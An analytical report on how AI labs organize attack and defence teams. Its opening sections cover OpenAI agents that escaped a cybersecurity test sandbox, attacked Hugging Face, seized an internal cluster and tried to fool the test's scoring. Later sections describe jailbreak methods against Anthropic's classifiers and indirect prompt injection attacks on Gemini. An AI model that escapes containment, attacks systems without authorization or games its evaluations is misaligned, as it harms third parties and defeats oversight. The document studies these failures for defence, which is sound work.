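This decision most needs an explanation, but OpenAI has not published one. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI wrote that the staff "advised", which suggests someone else may have made the final decision, but it is unclear who.

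An engineer might understandably hesitate to stop a test. ExploitGym runs can last for days, and ending one early wastes results that researchers are waiting for and may delay the safeguards that depend on them. If the alert had turned out to be harmless, whoever stopped the test would have had to justify the interruption, while letting it continue probably needed no justification. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only in July.

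The agents were so active that the service stopped working late on 4 July. A second alert, on 5 July, drew a much stronger response than the June alert had. Responders discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Stopping was much less disruptive at the second alert than in June, because the outage had in effect already forced a pause.

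The leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Another team had seen it in May, and on-call responders had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. Putting the attackers and defenders in one department might have fixed the communication failure between teams, but it would not obviously have fixed the one between the responders and their own leaders.

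On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart, but it has not said who gave the approval. Waiting longer would have meant fewer test results and would have been hard to defend once the service was running normally. The staff had repaired the flaw they had found, so they had some reason to think the problem was over, but they had not dealt with the models' tendency to look for another way out. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. Shortly after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

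The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had misused other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, during unrelated research. Someone who knew that in July might have suspected OpenAI's own models, but it is unclear whether anyone knew.

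Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led responders to the cause. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they discovered that credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage and of the models derived from it, whereas stopping on 27 June would have meant losing only one run of one test.

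OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter blog post that they "should" have.

Even without predicting an attack on another company, the on-call staff could see that agents were doing something the test did not allow. Hindsight does make the June decision look worse, however. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking systems without authorization, so the staff had no earlier disaster to compare it with. They also believed that the network where they saw the odd behaviour was closed.

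### New rules for stopping a test

As its first remedy, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The rules would also cover who can isolate a system and who notifies outsiders affected by an incident. The promise suggests that not everyone knew these answers in June. In late August, much of this was still a plan, and OpenAI had not published the names or job titles of the people with these powers.

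It is also developing severity levels that set in advance the response to each kind of misbehaviour. During training, the response could be immediate containment, a correction while the run continues, or a correction before the next run. Behaviours that may require escalation include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. OpenAI's staff had seen examples of both by the end of June.

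The most concrete change is a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real but still advised letting the test run. Under the new rule, that confirmation would be a reason to pause. The rule covers only severe alerts, so its effect depends largely on which alerts count as severe.

The half hour staff have to intervene begins when they receive the alert. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone intervenes. That is still fairly quick compared with the intrusion at Hugging Face, much of which Constantin reported took place within 13 hours. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants shutdowns to be fully automatic in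 severe cases.

The company now requires close monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, though the share varies considerably. A research manager could easily have thought this too expensive in June, before any accident had happened.

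OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to its finding about Astra, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

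Even so, the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. If the incident accounts for even part of that, stopping the June test would have been much less disruptive. But an engineer who stops a test annoys particular colleagues that day, while the harm from a disaster comes later and falls on the whole company. The 30-minute rule may help most by making a pause the expected choice, so that nobody has to defend it personally.

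OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee reviewed the investigation and the remedies. The new rules also rely on OpenAI's own teams to pause a test, so the company still has to restrain work whose results it wants.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

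OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their actions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The inquiry did not cover whether the safeguards were effective, how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its remedies would work. The sighting in May fell outside the dates, and none of the questions covered why staff let the test continue on 27 June or approved the restart on 7 July. Nearly everything the public knows about these decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

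The company could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either, and they had to request data instead of searching the company's systems. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

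METR also faced a less formal pressure. It depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators worried that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They acknowledged that this pressure had affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but stood by their conclusions.

In some respects the inquiry was more independent than its terms suggest. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They also disagreed with OpenAI's technical report, which emphasized that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, so that they could fool the scoring system.

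State officials may be able to ask the questions that METR and Redwood could not, because an attorney general does not need to agree with OpenAI on a list of questions first. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported.

### An engineering failure or an organizational one

There is a good case that this was an engineering failure that could have happened under any reporting structure. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. The test was also partly broken. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents were therefore working on problems that may have had no solution. They rarely gave up, and their training had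 sometimes rewarded them for getting around obstacles.

Other organizations had similar accidents that year. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one that happened during its own cybersecurity testing. Willison (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, wrote that Google knew in July that its model had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Google said the model stopped in each case once it determined that the target was real.

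Two organizations shared responsibility for the tests in which Claude models carried out the three break-ins. Anthropic had hired an outside company, Irregular, to provide the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between them, the machines had internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic considered this closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than a failure of the model's alignment. Having different organizations build the model and supply the test environment does not guarantee containment, and here the division of responsibility contributed to the mistake.

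Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester that does not sell models, also had an incident during testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had disabled some safety filters and given agents open internet access to see what they were capable of. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The agents did not have to escape a sandbox to get online, so this is better evidence about the danger of testing without safeguards than about the difficulty of containment.

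This many examples make it hard to blame the escape on OpenAI's structure, but they are less useful for explaining why the tests went on after staff had seen warnings. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. According to Out-Law, the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and quickly declared an incident and ended its tests.

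This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Both organizations acted after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, by which time every tester knew what such signs could mean. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, so Anthropic never faced the choice that OpenAI's on-call staff faced in June. The public record is also probably incomplete. Google did not disclose its cases until the Wall Street Journal asked about them, and other developers may have had accidents, or stopped tests in time, without telling anyone.

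The engineering explanation therefore accounts well for how the agents got out, but less well for why OpenAI let them continue for weeks. Even for those weeks, the evidence against a combined mandate is limited. OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it ran the attacks, was responsible for containing them and decided whether they should go on. But no public evidence shows that anyone kept the test running because they wanted its results. The better-documented problem is that people who saw the warnings did not get them to the people in charge.

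A single team that ran the tests and guarded the sandbox might have connected what staff saw in May with the outage in July. It might also have been more reluctant to interrupt its own work. A separate containment officer with the power to stop any test would have had less reason to hesitate on 27 June, but could have acted only if the on-call staff had thought the alert serious enough to pass on.

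## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Safeguards teams

Anthropic divides attack and defence differently from OpenAI, separating them between departments but combining them at lower levels. Its Frontier Red Team measures how dangerous the models could be, and a separate organization called Safeguards protects them against misuse. But Safeguards also employs attackers, and a research team that works closely with it attacks and defends the same filters.

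### Who attacks and who defends

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into the Anthropic Institute, a new unit for studying the risks of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, whose other teams study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy. The Institute's goal is to tell the world what Anthropic learns while building its models.

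The red team also does some defensive work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page includes "prototyping defenses" in the team's mission. The team has published research on provable inference, a way to check that an answer came from a particular model and that nobody tampered with it.

Safeguards builds and runs the protections on released models and maintains the rules for users. Anthropic's job advert *Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards* describes an attacker who works inside this organization. The specialist imitates criminals who exploit several weaknesses together, looks for payment fraud and manipulated accounts as well as misuse of the model, and works with product and engineering staff to fix problems.

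Of these groups, the Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic announced in 2025, combines offensive and defensive work most closely. It works on jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming and monitoring. Anthropic expected the team to get quick feedback on whether its solutions worked because it was close to Safeguards. The team's first leader, Mrinank Sharma, left the company in February 2026.

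Anthropic also has a Threat Intelligence team that finds and stops people who misuse Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

| Group | Attack work | Defence work | Known place in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Red Team | Measures the limits of models, finds flaws in software | Builds prototype defences | Anthropic Institute, under Jack Clark |
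| Red-team specialists in Safeguards | Attack Anthropic's products as a criminal would | Help other staff to repair them | Safeguards |
| Safeguards Research Team | Automates red-teaming | Develops filters and monitoring | Works closely with Safeguards |
| Threat Intelligence | Studies real attackers | Stops misuse, passes on lessons | Not stated |

Public sources do not show whether the Institute and Safeguards share a superior below the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If they do not, a dispute between the people who measure a danger and the people who protect against it could go up to him.

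### Who writes and who signs

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the following procedure:

1. The company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. It covers both what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, and it argues whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
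2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to appoint some of its directors.

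The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This extra check is sensible because any developer can make that argument, and it becomes easier to make as the industry gets more dangerous.

Like OpenAI's framework, the policy assigns duties to officers and unnamed experts instead of teams, so the Frontier Red Team could write the whole capabilities assessment or none of it. The policy doesn't require different people to write the capabilities and safeguards assessments. It also doesn't specify what happens if the two signatories disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the second signatory, so both signatories were then also responsible for building better models.

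The separation on paper used to be clearer:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of capabilities | Capability Report | Risk Report |
| Case for the safeguards | Separate Safeguards Report | The same Risk Report |
| When it is due | When a model is notably more capable than the last one fully tested | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of some new models |
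| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| Board and trust | Hear of a decision to deploy before it goes ahead | Hear after approval, and must approve in the case above |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required staff to show in a Capability Report that a model was well short of a threshold. If they could not, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. In principle, a weak or inconclusive test therefore led to stronger protections. Combining this report with the one on safeguards makes it easier to see how a danger and its safeguard fit together, but it also makes it easier for staff who are confident in the safeguard to understate the danger.

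A bigger change came with version 3.0, in February 2026. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it can still choose to pause in others. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

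Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic found that a rule requiring tests every three months had made its teams test often rather than well. But a strict rule also helps defenders inside a company, who can point to it when a colleague wants to launch before the protections are ready. Under the new policy, they can point to public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

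The company's own reviews have sometimes caught weak testing. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models' capabilities to be low. The people who made that judgement may have had an interest in a low score, though Anthropic also chose to publish the mistake.

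Later versions gave outsiders a larger role. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review, and it approves the reviewers. A full external review is required only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

That autumn, METR's voluntary *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR disagreed about an early warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed by then. METR had access to private data, and although Anthropic could redact the review, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

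Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes Claude's review of the company's case about misaligned models. This review could catch reasoning errors, but Claude is a strange choice of independent reviewer because the report is about whether people can trust Claude.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case of Anthropic attacking its own protections involves Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that a team led by Sharma described in January 2025. Each classifier is a model that sorts text as harmful or harmless. It guards the main model without changing it.

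The designers began with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what users may and may not ask about. It might allow questions about the chemistry of household cleaners but forbid instructions for making nerve gas. The designers then had a language model use the list to write thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content. They translated these into other languages and disguised them with known jailbreaking techniques, so the defence drew on knowledge of attacks from the start. They used the results to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

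For the first serious attack, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the guarded model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. The company estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None succeeded. But the guarded model was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so it was not ready for ordinary customers.

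The designers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that a model had written. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in the sample, and used 23.7% more computing power.

A 4.4% success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can ban people who keep making them, but the calculation shows why Anthropic was more interested in universal jailbreaks than in average success rates.

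In February 2025 the company opened a version to the public, with eight forbidden questions it had chosen. Over a week, 339 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

| Test | Who attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on the prototype | 183 outsiders | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
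| Automated test of the practical version | A language model | 10,000 prompts | 4.4% worked, against 86% without classifiers |
| Public challenge | 339 outsiders | About 3,700 hours | Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |

The first two tests made the classifiers look better than they were. The public challenge brought in new people who were willing to spend days on it, and they found weaknesses that earlier attackers had missed. However, the prototype was stricter than the version in the challenge, so some of the new weakness may have come from refusing fewer harmless questions.

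Anthropic began using the classifiers on a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It described a second generation in January 2026, after attackers had exposed two main weaknesses in the first. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or ask the model to disguise its answer in code words. The new classifier reads the question and the answer together, which makes both tricks easier to spot. To save computing power, a simple detector first reads signals from inside the main model and passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

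This increased the computation required by only about 1%, and the system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Within a year, the safeguard had come to need less computation, refuse fewer ordinary requests and apparently resist attacks better, and its designers had learned from the attacks what to change. This supports the hope that attackers help defenders, but much of the benefit came from outsiders whom Anthropic paid, so it is weaker evidence for putting attackers and defenders in one team.

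In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of matching those outsiders. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had only "moderate confidence" that it could do so by January 2027. It met the goal in October. Anthropic compared its automated attacker with submissions to the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

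A defender who can test a repair overnight has an advantage over one who must wait for the next bounty. The result also suggests that the human attackers had been missing serious weaknesses, so few findings from a bounty are poor evidence that a classifier is safe. But Anthropic chose the test, ran it and judged the result, and an internal attacker can share its designers' blind spots. Under the policy, bounties are part of the continuing protections, and government institutes also test the safeguards.

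### Finding flaws in other people's software

The Frontier Red Team also uses its attack skills to protect software that Anthropic does not own. In early 2026, its members used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine the code of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. In two weeks they found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

The team then tested whether Claude could turn the flaws into working attacks. It succeeded in only a few cases, and Anthropic called the results "crude". The attacks worked in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections, including the sandbox, which would have stopped them in a normal copy of Firefox. The experiment served both mandates, because Mozilla could fix the flaws and Anthropic learned how close Claude was to being a capable attacker.

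In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organizations that maintain important software, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. This programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's generally available models have filters that block most cybersecurity work. Vetted security professionals can apply for fewer blocks, in three tiers described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

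Finding flaws soon became easier than reviewing and fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of those, about one in eight.

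Anthropic's disclosure rules cover open-source software and closed-source software that it has permission to examine. *About this dashboard* explains that outside security firms check Claude's findings and notify the maintainers, who get time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Using outside firms protects volunteer maintainers from large numbers of false alarms and keeps Anthropic from being the only judge of its model's success.

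This equities decision is simpler than the NSA's because Anthropic has no intelligence staff who want to keep a flaw open. Anthropic can still be slow to share what it knows. A few weeks after the public list appeared, the security company VulnCheck complained in a blog post that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and that the policy contradicted itself about when details should come out. VulnCheck has an interest in prompt publication because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but a deadline does little to reassure anyone if it passes unnoticed.

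Glasswing's partners also worked under confidentiality agreements at first. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners had requested the agreements and Anthropic later loosened them so that partners could share information more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme left most of them out.

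The unreviewed findings are also a risk. Many will turn out to be harmless or mistaken, but the rest are vulnerabilities in widely used software that attackers could exploit. The theft of the NSA's tools shows the danger of keeping such a list for long. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and started a larger effort, which includes free scans for open-source projects on request.

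### How far the red team is from a release

Critics can object that a research institute is the wrong place for a red team. The Institute's public purpose is to study AI and explain it to the world, and its other staff include economists and social scientists. Someone who works there may hear about a launch late, or have no standing to object to it. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported that the team's head, Logan Graham, spent some of the summer publicly calling for safety standards across the industry. This work may be valuable, but it doesn't give the team a say in whether Anthropic releases the next version of Claude.

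The Institute could also change what the team looks for. A model breaking into a browser makes a better public demonstration than a small but worrying rise in a biology score. If Anthropic rewards the team for striking findings, the team could neglect the duller measurements on which Anthropic's thresholds depend. The President's Review Group had a similar worry about the NSA's managers.

However, a team outside the product organization has less reason to want a model to look safe, and Clark, a co-founder, can presumably get the chief executive's attention. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that the team's kind of work still matters, since the company gave up sales because of what the model could do to other people's software. But that decision came within weeks of the move to the Institute, so it reflects the old arrangement at least as much as the new one.

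OpenAI made the opposite choice in July, when it moved its safety teams closer to research. That probably makes it easier to act on a red team's unwelcome findings, though a red team can probably report them more easily under Anthropic's arrangement. Neither company has published enough about its internal disputes for outsiders to check this.

### One company above all the teams

Separating the red team from Safeguards does not make either team independent of Anthropic. The company went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that critics published a statement about the company's risk-taking the day before, and that it has more than 1,000 signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. Shareholders now have a direct interest in how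 soon each model comes out, and both teams ultimately work for them.

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news, so caution does not always lose a company its investors' support. The pause shows that the chief executive is willing to hold back a product, but not that anyone below him could have made that happen.

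Anthropic's main answer is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had begun working with these embedded evaluators and proposed that the law require them. Their independence depends on who pays them and what they may publish, and Anthropic has promised a proposal on funding and access by mid-December.

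Anthropic's search for accidents in its own tests suggests that outside reviewers can help even before they read anything. In July, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by Claude, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing runs contained a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

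## Break-fix cycles at Microsoft and Google

Anthropic's filters improved after people attacked them, but many of the attackers were outsiders. Microsoft and Google have published before-and-after figures for attacks by their own staff. These figures are the strongest public evidence that attackers and defenders gain from working closely together. Both companies used a break-fix cycle, in which attackers find failures, defenders repair them and the attackers try again. Microsoft has a central team that attacks what other teams build, while at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, several of the same researchers designed both the attacks and the defences.

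### How Microsoft's red team gets its work

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018 with a mandate to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. He wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that the team had since tested more than 100 generative AI applications, including every flagship Copilot (Microsoft's AI assistants) and every release of its Phi small language models. The team now employs a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). Microsoft's conventional red team, which attacks ordinary software, is still a separate organization, though the two increasingly work together.

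Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how products reach the central testers. The people building a product answer a few factual questions about it, and internal tools use the answers to assign requirements. The AI Red Team tests novel technologies that could have a large impact. Another central group reviews "sensitive uses", in which a system could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, injure them or restrict their human rights.

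Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, needed a sensitive-use review because it acts on the user's behalf. The reviewers and the red team identified the main risks together. Cowork's developers then ran their own tests and added protections, such as having Cowork ask for approval before it sends anything, unless the user has already given permission.

The red team can attack only a small part of what Microsoft makes. DIGIT reported that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods differ and one operation may cover several features, but most releases probably do not get their own operation.

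The red team's job is only to identify risks, and the product teams, which have the staff and money, have to fix the faults it finds. When Microsoft published its lessons from 100 generative AI products in January 2025, it described red-teaming as a first step, after which other groups measure and manage the harms. A newer tool, RAMPART, converts the red team's findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief. This should make repairs last longer, because developers can rerun an old attack after every change without calling the red team back.

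It is less clear whether the red team can hold up a release. Microsoft assigns the checks before release to assessment teams, which review the test results and protections at each checkpoint. A red-teamer who thought a repair was inadequate would presumably have to persuade them. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* describes an older arrangement for OpenAI's models, in which a joint safety board of the two companies examined each model and Microsoft then ran its own review. The red team therefore has no repairs of its own to defend, but it may also have no power to require them.

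### The Phi-3 models

Microsoft released the Phi-3 models in 2024, the smallest of which can run on a smartphone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) sets out the cycle that Microsoft used to make them safer:

1. Staff collected examples of safe behaviour. They adapted public datasets and wrote new examples to deal with problems the red team had reported.
2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones so that it would stay useful.
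3. They tested several versions on standard benchmarks and chose the most promising.
4. The red team attacked those versions. It imitated both an ordinary user who simply asks for harmful content and a more skilled one who uses known jailbreaks. Software automated many of the attacks, and people checked the scores.
5. Staff used the benchmarks and the red team's findings to list the remaining weaknesses, which determined what went into the next round of training.

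Microsoft says it went through "several rounds" but doesn't say how many. Afterwards it ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models with and without this training. The models with the training gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average.

That figure probably makes the models look safer than they are, because the red team's findings had also guided the training, which would help the models less against new attacks. Microsoft's automated benchmarks, which are separate from the red team's tools, show more mixed results. In its jailbreak test, the three Phi-3 models produced harmful content in 11% to 12% of cases, compared with 15% for the older Phi-2. When asked to continue a harmful text, they did so in 1% of cases or fewer, compared with about 3% for Phi-2. The comparison is rough because Phi-2 is a different model, but it suggests that the size of the improvement depended heavily on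 the type of attack.

The training also seems to have made the model refuse more harmless prompts. In a public test of refusals, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of inappropriate prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones, while Phi-2 had refused almost none of either kind. If a company counts only harmful answers, a break-fix cycle will favour a model that refuses too much, so somebody also has to count unnecessary refusals, as Microsoft did.

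The red team worked independently of the people who trained Phi-3, and the harms it looked for did not always match those in the training data. The trainers ran their quick experiments without the red team and shared only shortlisted versions with it. The 75% fall is therefore evidence for regular exchange between separate teams, a looser arrangement than a single team that both attacks and defends.

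### What Microsoft has reported since

Microsoft's 2026 report describes similar cycles but gives fewer numbers. The developers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in autumn 2025, first tested it without protections and found it could produce some harmful pictures. They switched on filters, attacked the model again with hostile prompts and added detectors for the cases that got through. They then tried a public benchmark, which revealed a few more such cases. Finally, they made the filters stricter about images of children, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures too.

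The developers built a testing platform from this experience and used it on MAI-Image-2 the following spring. A manual review of more than 2,000 images from the newer model found only a very small number that were potentially harmful. The account does not give the failure rate at each stage, so readers cannot tell which fix helped most. Microsoft also reports "a higher degree of resistance" to attack for Copilot Cowork without giving a figure.

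The image team ran much of this cycle itself, alongside Microsoft's central tests, so attack and repair were less separate than they had been for Phi-3. But there is no before-and-after figure to compare with the 75%. Even such a figure might be weak evidence, because Microsoft researchers have found serious problems with the validity of common red-team metrics.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google's best-documented programme concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. For example, if a user asks Gemini, Google's AI model, to summarize an email in which a stranger has hidden an instruction, Gemini may forward the user's private information instead. Models are vulnerable because they do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read.

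*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continuously attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. It uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they face. The researchers gave Gemini invented conversations containing details such as passport numbers, and automated attackers kept revising a hidden instruction until it worked. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini used a tool to send the correct information to the attacker.

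The researchers began with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences against such attacks. In every setting, at least one of the three main attackers succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations, and developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10. These tests covered only the model itself, and Google's public version had further protections.

The researchers next tried eight defences, most of them from earlier research, and let the attackers adapt to each. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defence gave the attacker confusing feedback while leaving the model vulnerable.

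The team then generated thousands of variations on the successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked. Google used these examples to train Gemini 2.5. The examples included attacks on an email tool but none on a calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the training generalized beyond the tools in the examples.

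| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The percentages are the success rates of the best attack of each kind. On average, they fell from about 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of approximately 47%, but it is a drop of 47 percentage points, which is slightly more than half of the original rate.

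The improvement was very uneven. Beam search, which adds apparently meaningless characters to an instruction, almost stopped working. The other two methods use ordinary language, and tree search still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably limited its gains against these attacks. They had sometimes found that models that follow instructions better are easier to attack.

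They also tried 1,799 old attacks that they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They wrote that stopping there would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. In this case, people who had built a defence then published a result that made it look much weaker, so testing one's own work does not always lead to overstated results.

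### What remained after the training

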